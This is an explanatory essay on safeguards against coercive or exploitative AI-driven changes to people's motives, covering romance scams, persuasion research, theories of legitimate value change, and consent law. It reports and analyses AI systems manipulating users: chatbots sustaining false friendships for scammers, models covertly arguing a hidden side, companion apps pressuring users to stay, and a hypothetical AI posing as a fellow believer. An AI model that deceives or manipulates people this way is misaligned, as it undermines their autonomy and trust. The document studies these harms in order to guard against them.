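# Safeguards against coerced or exploited changes to people's minds by AI

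## What mental modification by AI is and who might misuse it

Mental modification means deliberately changing a person's motives, beliefs, emotions or attention through words, surroundings, drugs or devices. Teachers, advertisers, therapists and preachers have long done this. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds programs that can talk with millions of people at once, remember what each person said and keep going for months. Later, AI may help design drugs and brain implants. Safeguards against coerced or exploited mental modification are the rules, tests and technical limits that stop an employer, a government, a criminal or a movement from using these methods on people who have not freely agreed. The subject draws on medical ethics, human rights law, the psychology of persuasion and AI safety research.

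In 2024 a Chicago-area man who goes by the name Grant met "Kay" on Facebook Dating. According to FOX 32 Chicago's *Loving A Lie*, they talked every day for months, often by video, before Kay mentioned that she made money trading cryptocurrency and offered to show him how. He started with $100. After the trading app showed profits and a test withdrawal of a few thousand dollars went through, he kept investing, eventually using a $40,000 loan. He lost $70,000. A cybersecurity expert who saw the screenshots judged the profile AI-generated within five seconds, but nobody has established how much of the conversation a program wrote.

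Grant came out of those months with false beliefs about Kay and the app, and with a new desire to trade. Trading was Kay's idea, and he came to care about it enough to go into debt. Whoever ran Kay had planned for that, and Grant had never agreed to let anyone try to change what he wanted.

### The basic terms

Motives are what a person wants and cares about, as distinct from what they believe. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might give that person a false belief by convincing them that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or the person might have the facts right but, under pressure that goes unnoticed in the conversation, come to feel that economic need should take priority over the forest, in which case their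 motive has changed.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, sort influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation, and divide persuasion into rational and manipulative kinds. Rational persuasion changes a mind by giving reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation changes a mind by deception, or by using a weakness in a way that bypasses the person's judgment. It can work without false statements, for instance by playing on guilt. Coercion gets agreement by a threat, or by leaving the person no acceptable alternative. Exploitation gets agreement by taking unfair advantage of need, dependence, illness, youth or ignorance.

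Real conversations can mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. A rule that gives the whole conversation a single label will misclassify that coach, so designers do better to assess each technique separately. El-Sayed and colleagues left out coercion and exploitation because they considered an AI's capacity for them still largely hypothetical. That is reasonable when the AI acts alone, but not when a person is misusing it. An employer, for example, can threaten to dismiss a worker while having the AI talk to them in a friendly way.

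Informed consent is agreement by a competent person who understands the proposal, is free to refuse and can withdraw. Grant agreed to every transfer but never gave informed consent. Two rights support the requirement for informed consent. Freedom of thought is the human right to form and hold thoughts without interference. According to *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, states may not limit this right even in a public emergency. The brief also cites a UN expert who interprets the right to include protection from "impermissible alteration of thought". Mental integrity is the right not to have one's mind altered or harmed without consent. Lawyers still disagree about how much of it has the same absolute protection.

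### Four routes to a person's motives

One-to-one conversation is the route most people already encounter. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why it differs from older mass persuasion: the program adjusts to each reply, a long exchange can move someone in steps too small to notice, and humans review at most a small fraction of the conversations. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Among other things, they looked for people who hand their moral judgments over to the AI. Severe cases, such as users who said they trusted only the AI's ethical guidance, occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have at least ten thousand severe cases daily. The users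 nearly always asked for the moral judgments themselves, and nobody had set Claude up to shift their values. An operator who wanted to shift users' values would be starting with people who already ask the AI for moral judgments.

Long relationships are another way to manipulate people, and criminals have built an industry on them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people that the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff followed scripts to make first contact and build trust over weeks or months, before managers took over to extract the money. The researchers then ran a seven-day trial in which 22 participants believed they were texting with two people, one of which was actually a large language model, the kind of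 program behind chatbots. Participants trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, against 18% for the human operators. The trial was small, and doing a favour in a study is a much smaller step than borrowing $40,000, but the model did keep up a false friendship for a week.

Some scams are already partly automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men, using both staff who typed into ChatGPT and an automated chatbot. Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters that the network probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month.

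A third route is to control what a person sees. Thought develops through contact with other people and with information, so whoever selects these influences what the person comes to want. Software already ranks much of what people read and watch. Scammers do a cruder version by hand when they persuade a target to move from a dating site to an encrypted app, away from the site's safeguards. In the future, one AI system could select nearly everything a person reads, hears and watches, and keep adjusting the selection to strengthen one particular want.

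The last route is physical, and it has the widest gap between what exists now and what is forecast. Drugs can already change what people want, and people take semaglutide, sold as Ozempic, partly to want less food. But nobody has an AI-designed drug, pattern of brain stimulation or implant that installs a chosen motive such as loyalty to a firm. For that to happen, AI would have to greatly speed up neuroscience and drug design, and complex motives would need physical mechanisms that a precise intervention could target. The second condition is the doubtful one. Semaglutide imitates a hormone that helps regulate appetite, and no comparable mechanism is known for loyalty.

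Extreme persuasion, the ability to change minds far better than the most skilled humans can, is also still a prediction. The model in the seven-day trial outperformed ordinary operators, which is a much lower standard.

### Four misusers and the lever each holds

Employers have power over workers because they control their income. Suppose a firm gives its staff an AI coach and sets it to make them more willing to work overtime and less sympathetic to the union, over months of daily check-ins. The firm would not have to deceive anyone, because a worker who needs the wage may accept the coach knowing exactly what it is for. This kind of imbalance is familiar in law. ODIHR lists unequal power at work among the circumstances scholars consider when judging how serious an interference with someone's mind is, alongside childhood, old age, mental disability and custody.

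A government that wants to change people's minds can use legal force. It can make attendance compulsory, detain people, run the schools and order treatment, and its subjects usually cannot leave. States have a long record of trying to reshape thought, with Nazi propaganda the worst case. The share of the world's people living under autocracies rose from 50% in 2003 to 71% in 2023, according to a count that ODIHR cites. The AI-assisted attempts that have come to light so far are modest by comparison. Sophia reported that OpenAI banned an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement over a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. A state has to rely on deceit abroad because its police have no authority there.

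Criminals rely mostly on deceit. They cannot fire or arrest anyone, so their schemes depend on the victim misunderstanding who is talking and why. They also switch stories freely. For example, the group described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes at the same time.

Religious, political and violent movements give their members company and a purpose, which members lose if they leave. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) retells reporting on "spiralism", a pattern that the AI researcher Adele Lopez noticed across thousands of chatbot conversations. Users came to believe in a mystical force called the Spiral and felt a duty to spread the word. The account is second-hand, and many of the believers' posts drew almost no readers. Their sense of mission seems to have developed with no organisation behind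 it, whereas an extremist group that set out to recruit this way would also supply the organisation. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation, set up after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has tested 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalising their users.

### Why changed motives are harder to protect against than false beliefs

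*I want to cry, I want to vomit* (Linderman, 2026) tells the story of Jean Booth, an American who met "Donnie", supposedly a soldier overseas, on a dating site in January 2025. Donnie may well have been a human scammer throughout. Friends warned her from the start. In April she found his photographs on a stranger's Facebook page, then drove to an address he had given her and met another woman who was sending him money. Days later Booth wrote to the woman that she was being drawn back in and wanted to help him. In August she sent another $5,000, though she knew in the back of her mind that Donnie did not exist. She gave him more than $90,000 over 237 days.

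Her belief was never fully corrected. She kept some hope, and she had stopped looking for a home because Donnie had asked her to move into his, so she had more to lose by doubting him. Her friends could argue with her about the photographs, but they had no comparable way to argue with her attachment to him, and she kept paying even after most of the belief had been corrected.

False beliefs can also be stubborn. According to Sharma and colleagues, most Claude users who had acted on conspiracy theories that the AI confirmed went on believing them. But an outsider can check whether someone's neighbours are spying on them. There is no comparable check for what a person ought to care about, so the outsider has to ask the person, who answers based on their current motives. Before the AI coach arrives, the hypothetical worker would say that nobody should tamper with her wish to be home by six,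 but six months later she may call the change growing up.

Most protection starts with a complaint. People object to a change in their minds once they notice it, but they are unlikely to notice a thorough change in their motives, so the complaint may never come. In their main sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs that false beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions out of line with the user's own values in 0.018%. They found no case of distorted value judgments, but they warn against taking comfort from that, because their method detects this kind of harm only if the user voices it in the same conversation. They compare the process to losing oneself in a relationship and noticing years later. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with the potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average.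 Approval fell well below average only where there were signs that values or actions had in fact been distorted, and those signs were often the user's own expressions of regret.

Repair is awkward for the same reason, because restoring the old motive would mean changing the person's mind again, this time against their present wishes. A safeguard also cannot treat contentment with a change as a sign that something is wrong, because parents, converts and recovering addicts also endorse what they have become, mostly with good reason.

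### The designer's tasks in order

The work has a natural sequence, because triggering a limit requires measuring the harm, which in turn requires agreeing on what the harm is.

1. Define the wrong. A teacher and a fraudster both change what people want, and the test that separates them cannot rest on the changed person's approval alone.
2. Set the consent standard: what the person must understand, how free the refusal must be, and what withdrawal means for someone whose wish to withdraw may itself have been altered.
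3. Measure the power. Persuasion experiments usually report a percentage-point shift, the change in average agreement on a 0 to 100 scale compared with a control group. That suits opinions better than it suits motives.
4. Limit the power by staged limits, restrictions that tighten as measured persuasive power rises and loosen as tested defences arrive.
5. Build better defences, since broad limits also catch honest teaching and therapy. There is a long way to go: Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam dialogues through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them, probably because each message looks harmless by itself.
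6. Write the law, starting from what existing rights and statutes already forbid.
7. Fit the result to each misuser. A notice that the friendly voice is an AI could have helped Grant. It does nothing for a worker who knows that already and needs the job.

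## How to tell a wrongful change of motives from a legitimate one

People can disagree about whether a new motive is a good one, which makes this natural test of a change of motives hard to apply. The hypothetical worker whose AI coach makes her keen on overtime would answer differently before and after the coaching, and her manager, her union and her children would each have their own view.

When a person's values change, it is not obvious whether the earlier or the later ones should take priority. Nearly everyone's values change over a lifetime, as Pettigrew observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), and philosophers have hardly considered what that means for autonomy. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) considers people in the later stages of dementia who have lost touch with things that used to matter to them. Their carers have to decide whether the former values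 still count, although people ordinarily ignore what someone used to care about when working out what is best for them now. A person's judgment can also get worse over time, as in Derek Parfit's example of poets who become worse judges of their own work, which Wilkinson cites in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003).

Outside observers are no better at judging a change by its outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues say an AI that persuades people to count calories will help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They argue that people disagree about such outcomes but widely agree that manipulation is a wrong way to bring them about. There is also a political reason to judge the process instead. An official with the power to rule that some motives are bad and must be reversed would be deciding what citizens may want, which the safeguards are largely meant to prevent.

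Judging a change of motives by how it came about has a drawback, since a person can arrive at a cruel ambition by entirely fair means. Safeguards against mental modification would allow that change and leave ordinary law to deal with what the person does.

### Ammann's account of legitimate change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence how they change. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures rather than the merit of its decisions. She considers a change of values legitimate to the extent that people determine it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it as it happens.

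She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely. He struggles at first but gradually comes to love the music, and he could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. She may have chosen freely to attend the first few meetings, but the cult's methods then undermine her ability to pull out. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks the next video, began showing a stream of clips about it. Within weeks Finley is obsessed. All three end up with the same harmless taste, so the taste itself cannot be what is wrong with Elsa's case.

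Daniel's case draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea of aspiration, which answers an old puzzle about how anyone can rationally work towards a value they do not yet have. Before the change, Daniel gets nothing out of jazz, so he seems to have no reason to make the effort, and afterwards he no longer needs one. The philosopher L. A. Paul concludes from cases like parenthood that such changes fall outside rational choice. Callard answers that the aspirant already has a faint, partial sense of the good in question, which is reason enough to take the next step. On this account, Daniel is the author of the change even though he cannot fully understand at the start what he is aiming at, whereas Elsa's love of jazz came from other people's techniques.

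Finley's is the hard case, and Ammann leaves it between the other two. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley had no inkling to follow, and the software served the company's revenue more than Finley's curiosity. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. The paper's diagram has the system's choices at one end, its reward at the other, and the user's state of mind among the things in between. If a path from choice to reward runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. A recommender that earns reward over many sessions gains when Finley becomes more eager and easier to predict. It may lack the data or ability to act on this incentive, but designers can look for the path before release.

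One of several readers who objected to Ammann's account thought that people overstate how bad value change is. The reader claimed that cults lose nearly all their recruits, and that everyone takes on the values of a new social group, at first as a pretence and later sincerely. The reader preferred to tolerate a wide range of values and use common sense to rule out the rest. Ammann replied that the limits of that range would be hard to draw, that changes near the limits could lead people past them, and that common sense has itself changed dramatically over the centuries. Her reply seems right but incomplete, and the point about cults shows only that they are bad at changing people's values.

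The same reader also considered two simpler tests. Under the first, a change is illegitimate if something physically intrudes on the brain, but this would make antidepressants illegitimate. Under the second, a change is legitimate if it comes from voluntary use, but this would include a patient who willingly takes a pill and suffers an effect on the mind that nobody foresaw. Ammann had already conceded that self-determination is not a complete answer, and she planned to test the idea further on parenting and education.

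Another reader asked about changes that a person cannot interrupt, comparing them to a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway is dangerous. The reader questioned why a person must be able to stop if both their present self and a wiser, better-informed future self would approve of the change. Ammann granted that the objection had force, but she doubted that there is a single wiser self to consult, and nobody can know in practice what it would accept. She admitted that her standard would forbid some good changes, including a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she kept it because she thought that giving it up risked much worse. Designers face a more everyday version of this problem. Some addiction treatment works because patients bind themselves in advance, so "able to stop" sometimes has to mean "able to stop at agreed points".

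A final commenter observed that powerful people have always shaped values for their own ends, citing jingoism and the worship of career success, and Ammann agreed. Nobody judges legitimacy from a neutral position, and the worker's wish to be home by six was also shaped by past influences. The standard can still compare the processes that shape values, and a year of private coaching by a program the employer pays for is a worse process than most.

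### Manipulation, one technique at a time

Self-determination describes a whole episode, but someone reviewing a chatbot's messages needs finer distinctions. El-Sayed and colleagues divide manipulation into techniques that bypass reason, which work without the person noticing, and techniques that counter it, such as stirring up a fear that the person is well aware of but that overrides their better judgment. They also say that rational persuasion has to suit its audience, so sound reasons in technical language that the listener cannot follow amount to manipulation disguised as reasoning.

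The paper then lists six mechanisms through which a text-based AI can persuade, and ranks them by the risk that the process itself damages a person's decision-making, whatever the outcome.

| Mechanism | Some of the features listed | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | posing as a human, false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating, threats, promises of reward | Higher |
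| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | a name, "I" and "me", simulated feeling | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | defaults, decoy options, selective facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | remembering the user, adapting to views or personality | Lower |

Trust and rapport come in the middle because honest advisers need them as much as swindlers do. They are riskier from an AI than from a person because they suggest a bond that El-Sayed and colleagues believe an AI cannot have. Personalisation comes last because fitting good reasons to the listener is part of honest argument. But it also makes the worse techniques more effective. Fearmongering, for example, works better when aimed at someone known to be anxious. El-Sayed and colleagues call the order inexact and invite others to contest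 it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed policy, money or health with a model that was secretly arguing for one side. In one version the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it only the hidden goal. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so counting these cues in transcripts is not a reliable way to forecast harm. The process can still be judged wrong, because trying to get around someone's reason is wrong even when it fails.

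Many definitions of manipulation require intent to manipulate. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that this fits a fraudster using a chatbot but not a system that manipulates without anyone having planned it, which may be the greater danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Safeguard designers can avoid part of the dispute by assessing the techniques a system uses and the behaviour its training rewards, and leaving intent to the courts, where it bears on blame.

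### Does later endorsement make a change acceptable?

All this inspection would be unnecessary if it were enough to ask the person afterward whether they approve of the change. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see the point of them. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) extends the idea to adults, using the example of emergency medical research, where nobody can ask the patient beforehand.

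Chwang separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You may be glad it happened and still want compensation for the bag. Consent, whether given before or after the act, means not minding what the other person did, to the point of giving up any claim against them. This distinction makes the test much better, because the worker may like her new enthusiasm for overtime and still resent the coaching. We should therefore ask her whether she minds what the firm did.

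Even the improved test fails when the process that changes a person's motives also produces their approval of the change. An employer who instils only a taste for overtime may face complaints later, but one who also instils gratitude towards the coach will get thanks. If later approval made the change acceptable, the more thorough manipulator would have the better defence. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* illustrates the problem with a pill that replaces a person's goals, career and loved ones and leaves them more satisfied for life. Everyone who takes it would presumably be pleased with the result, but their approval would not reassure someone who does not want to take it.

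Chwang counts mind control among the four most serious objections to later consent. He generally answers objections to later consent by showing that they apply equally to advance consent, which everyone accepts. The same answer could be given here, since a manipulator can produce advance consent too. But people trust advance consent only because they exclude the cases in which someone manufactured it. An assessor who relies on later consent must exclude such cases too, and so still has to inspect the process that produced the approval.

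The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest how the test would perform. In one group of about fifty cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about the same size, users who believed conspiracy theories mostly showed no such regret. Both groups are small, and some users may not have voiced their regret, but we should expect this pattern, because asking people afterwards detects changes that conflict with the rest of what they think and want, and misses changes they have come to accept.

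Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Wilkinson mentions George Sher's condition that the endorsement should respond to reasons. An assessor could offer the worker good reasons against overtime and see whether she gives them any weight. This would expose crude indoctrination, but a skilled manipulator could distort a person's sense of which reasons matter while leaving her otherwise reasonable. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. That works well for a choice like Grant's loan, because he probably wouldn't have borrowed $40,000 if he had known what the trading app was. It works less well for motives, because the worker might still have the motive the coach gave her under better conditions, and the theory would need a rule for whether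 to remove it first.

Timothy Aylsworth, writing about advertising, applies the endorsement test to the process instead of the result: shaping someone's desires is justifiable if the person accepts, or would accept, how it happens. This is the most useful of the repairs. It explains why an app that nags someone into wanting to run is acceptable if they chose to download it, while the same nagging from an insurer's hidden program would be wrong. But the acceptance has to come from the person as they were before the process changed them, and feeling in control is poor evidence that it does. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) reviews evidence that outside influences can manipulate a person's sense of control. In its simulations, an AI's influence on people's values changed those values drastically even when ten to a hundred times weaker than other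 influences.

Wilkinson notes L. W. Sumner's view that an endorsement can be genuine even if indoctrination led to it. That may be true of a woman who grew up in a strict sect, examined its teachings at forty and kept them. Her later endorsement is a good reason for others to leave her alone now, but it does not excuse whoever indoctrinated her. A safeguard has to keep these two judgments separate.

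### Delacroix on a harm that deliberation misses

On the accounts so far, a change of motives is wrongful because it gets around a person's judgment. Sylvie Delacroix of King's College London thinks this leaves something out. Her argument, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Delacroix on Conversational AI and Receptivity to Emergent Salience* (2026), is that accounts based on bypassed or exploited deliberation cannot explain the sense that something has gone wrong with the manipulated person who endorses who she has become.

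In Delacroix's view, they miss a capacity that operates before any reflection, the ability to notice that something matters when nothing in one's habits marks it as important. She calls this receptivity to emergent salience. It keeps habits open to change from within, and it depends on surroundings that can still offer people something their record does not predict. A chatbot with its memory switched on tailors its answers to each user's profile. Delacroix argues that, over time, this narrows what the user can perceive as significant, and that this is a harm even if no one has done anything wrong. Persuasion experiments and clinical reports would not detect it, because the user's beliefs may stay exactly the same and the user may be content or even proud.

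Daniel's change began with an inkling at a concert that bored him. An assistant that knew him as a man who falls asleep at jazz would have had no reason to send him to another concert. He would then have lost his chance to become a jazz lover, even though no one had manipulated him. Ammann's account covers this kind of loss, since she holds that AI can do wrong by preventing legitimate changes as well as by causing illegitimate ones.

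Delacroix's view also conflicts with El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking of mechanisms. They put personalisation at the bottom because it leaves judgment intact, whereas she sees it as the main source of the harm. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* offers some evidence for part of the mechanism. It describes a study of two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a language model, in which a condensed user profile in the model's memory increased agreeableness the most. But no one has yet shown that personalisation narrows people's capacity to notice things, which is a different effect from making models agreeable. Old friends and people in small towns also treat others according to their past behaviour. For now, Delacroix's argument supports design choices, such as letting users switch off memory, better than it supports a prohibition.

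### A checklist and three cases

The following five questions are for reviewers who must assess a transcript by a deadline. They draw on the accounts of Ammann, Carroll and El-Sayed.

1. Covertness: does the person know that someone is trying to change what they want, and how? A yes is not enough to clear the system. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites findings that users who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influenced them.
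2. Pressure: does the system use threats, guilt, false urgency or the loss of something the person needs?
3. Use of weakness: does it work through illness, loneliness, debt, youth or ignorance in order to get a result that the person would otherwise resist?
4. Ability to stop: can the person slow down, leave or change direction, and does the system let them? *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes six tactics that companion apps use when a user says goodbye. They keep people talking longer than they intended, through psychological pressure and not enjoyment. Hints that the user will miss out may do so without being noticed, while harsher tactics are more likely to provoke a backlash.
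5. Interests served: who gains if the change succeeds? The user usually cannot tell. Participants in *AI and My Values* (2026) could read the AI's reasoning and still could not judge whether it served them or a hidden objective. The reviewer has to look at the contract, the instructions and what the training rewards.

Pressure and the ability to stop deserve the most weight, because a person who can still stop can correct most other faults. The three cases below are hypothetical.

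The first case is an AI therapist for a man with depression, who signs up because he has stopped wanting anything and would like to want things again. He knows what the program is for. The third question is whether the program uses his weakness against him, and here it works on a weakness he came to have treated. It is less clear whose interests the program serves. Sharma and colleagues found that users who were strongly attached to Claude most often gave it the role of a substitute therapist. Some heavily dependent users dismissed human help and were distressed by message limits. A company that charges by the month profits from that dependence. The program fails the test if it tries to make him feel guilty when he says goodbye.

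But suppose he wants to quit in the sixth week, when the treatment starts to hurt, and the program gives him honest reasons to stay. A good human therapist might do the same, but so might a program that a company had tuned to keep subscribers, and a reader could not tell them apart from the transcript alone. A crisis also changes the answers. Sharma and colleagues hold that when a user is in acute danger, immediate safety should come before leaving decisions to the user, so some pressure may be right.

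The second case is a recruiter's chatbot that talks for several weeks to a nurse who already has a job. It says at the start that it is an AI working for a rival hospital. It may openly favour that hospital and give true facts about pay and hours, but inventing a deadline would fail the test for pressure. The difficult version involves no lies. The nurse mentions that she has been lonely since moving to the city, and from then on the chatbot talks mostly, and truthfully, about how close the new team is. That could be considerate personalisation, or it could be using her loneliness to sell a job. It would help to know whether the chatbot also mentioned the night shifts, since presenting facts selectively is on El-Sayed and colleagues' list. If it did, the checklist doesn't settle the case. The checklist is also hard to apply to an unemployed nurse who cannot afford to refuse, because the pressure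 on her is real but comes from her rent rather than from the chatbot.

In the third case an AI talks a man out of the belief that his neighbours belong to a surveillance ring. If he knows the AI's purpose, can end the conversation and gets evidence he can check, the change easily counts as legitimate. The evidence may also be what persuades him, since Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments in which the amount of factual information in an AI's replies affected its persuasiveness more than personalisation did. His motives may change along with the belief, because he may lose a cause and the friends who shared it, but that change follows from learning the truth.

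Suppose a man's belief in a conspiracy theory makes him afraid of his neighbours, and he blocks anyone who says they want to correct him. An AI therefore joins his online forum posing as a fellow believer. Every fact it offers is accurate, he can leave whenever he likes, and the change would benefit him. The AI's approach still fails the test for covertness, and the AI has lied about what it is. If a reviewer forbids the approach, the man stays afraid, but allowing it means accepting a method that a government could use on any belief it chose to call a conspiracy theory. Requiring the man's permission first would not resolve this, because he would refuse.

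## What informed consent to a change of mind should require

If agreement has to come from the person as they were before the change, someone must obtain it in advance. Medicine and research have long had rules for that, but those rules assume that the person will still be able to judge the result, complain about it or ask to stop. That assumption is safe for a knee operation but less safe for a program that alters what someone cares about, because the program may also alter what they think of it.

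### The elements of consent

Modern rules on informed consent go back to the Nuremberg Code, ten principles that American judges set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners. Its first principle makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have the legal capacity to agree, be free from force, fraud, deceit and duress, and know enough about the experiment and its hazards to make a sound decision. The ninth principle lets the subject end the experiment. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) set principles for medical research in general. In the United States, the Common Rule, part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), binds federally funded studies. Together, these documents cover disclosure, understanding, competence, voluntariness and withdrawal. All five become less reliable when the intervention acts on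 the mind that the person uses to consent.

Under the Common Rule, researchers must disclose what a reasonable person would want to know, starting with the key information. For surgery, that mostly means risks to the body. Someone considering a change of motives would also want to know which desires the provider intends to strengthen or weaken, what else tends to change with them, and who is paying. They should hear from people who quit as well as from current users. An AI composes its replies during the conversation, so the provider cannot disclose their wording in advance, but the provider can disclose the goal it set for the AI and the behaviour it rewarded in training.

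Understanding is a separate requirement, because people sign consent forms they don't understand. HHS, the US health department, tells researchers to describe a study in language participants can follow. Doctors often check understanding by asking patients to explain the plan in their own words. A person could explain a proposed change to their motives this way and still have no idea what living with the new motives would be like.

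Competence is the ability to understand a procedure and its risks rationally. Tests for it examine a person's reasoning, which may be as good as ever after their motives have changed. Suppose the worker with the AI coach agrees to a second, stronger course. She is as intelligent and well informed as before, but she now gives the firm's interests more weight, and a competence test would not detect that. The assessor also has to ask whether she would have agreed to the second course before she took the first.

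To make consent voluntary, the Common Rule requires that people have enough time to consider and face as little coercion or undue influence as possible. Coercion usually brings to mind outside pressures, such as the fear of losing a job, but a persuasive AI can also make a person want to agree. For example, a companion app might spend three months building a user's affection and then offer a "deeper" version of itself. The app has made no threats, but it has had that time to shape the person who must now decide. Whoever asks for consent should therefore have had no part in that influence.

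Mental modification weakens the right to withdraw more than any other element of consent. The Nuremberg Code lets subjects stop when continuing "seems" impossible to them, but mental modification can change how things seem. According to Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024), the latest revision of the Declaration treats consent as an ongoing process. Asking for consent again at intervals works well for side effects that people notice and dislike, but less well for changes in motives, because each answer comes from someone the program has changed further. The new motives may also remain after the person stops.

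### John Doe's consent to brain surgery

The Wayne County Circuit Court faced several of these problems in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the first case to rule on psychosurgery, which is brain surgery meant to change emotions or behaviour. In 1955 the state had committed a man, whom the court called John Doe, to a mental hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". He was charged with murdering and then raping a student nurse, but he never stood trial.

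Seventeen years later, two doctors at a state clinic, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, got public money to study uncontrollable aggression. They planned to compare surgery on the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion, with a drug that acts on male hormones. They wanted 24 patients but found only Doe suitable for the surgery. They would first put fine wires into his brain to record its activity and look for points where a weak current set off his violence. If they found an abnormal area, they would destroy or remove it.

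Doe and his parents signed a consent form, though his parents later testified that they had agreed only to the wires. Separate committees approved the science and the consent. Shortly before the planned operation, a lawyer named Kaimowitz alerted a newspaper and went to court. The state then withdrew the funding, and the doctors dropped the plan. The judges ordered Doe's release because his detention was unconstitutional, but they still ruled on the surgery because the state could revive the plan.

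The consent form included a warning that the current might make Doe want to commit an aggressive or sexual act, and a promise that enough people would be present to control him. It also listed the risks of infection, bleeding, paralysis, difficulties with speech and thinking, and death. But it did not mention that psychosurgery often flattens the emotions and leaves people apathetic, which the judges learned at trial. The form therefore described the risks to Doe's body much more fully than the risks to his emotional life, which the surgery was meant to change.

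The judges found the consent invalid on three grounds:

- Competence: Doe was intelligent enough to follow the proposal, but staff had made nearly every decision for him for 17 years. He testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he preferred. The judges held that this kind of life wears down a person's capacity to decide about something irreversible, and that a parent or guardian cannot fill the gap.
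- Knowledge: so little was certain about the operation that nobody could have told Doe enough to make an informed choice.
- Voluntariness: the hospital controlled whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family, and his release might depend on cooperating. He had agreed partly to show that he was a cooperative patient.

The judges also based their decision on the Constitution, reasoning that if the First Amendment protects expressing ideas, it must also protect the ability to produce them, which the surgery could damage. They held that no privacy deserves more protection than that of a person's mind.

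According to a footnote in the case, a member of the consent committee asked Doe, while he was waiting in the clinic for the wires, whether he would seek the surgery if he were not confined. Doe said he would, if tests showed it would help. Once he was free, he withdrew his consent. His release may have changed his answer, but by then he had also been through a trial full of expert testimony, so he may have learned more about the risks. Either way, a designer should give more weight to what people choose once they are free of pressure than to their assurances that the pressure makes no difference.

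The court's reasoning about voluntariness in *Kaimowitz* also applies to people outside hospitals, who can likewise depend on whoever proposes to change their minds. The ruling itself comes from one state trial court and covers only experimental psychosurgery on people held against their will. The judges said detained patients could still consent to accepted brain surgery, and that their answer on experimental psychosurgery might change as medicine advanced. The ruling can seem heavy-handed, because it rules out consent for a whole class of people, including any who wanted the operation for good reasons.

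### Not knowing what the new motives will be like

Doe's doctors might one day have learned enough to answer every factual question about the surgery, but L. A. Paul's doubts about choosing parenthood rationally rest on a kind of ignorance that such answers would not remove. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, as when someone who has only ever seen black and white first sees colour. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does this and also changes what the person cares about.

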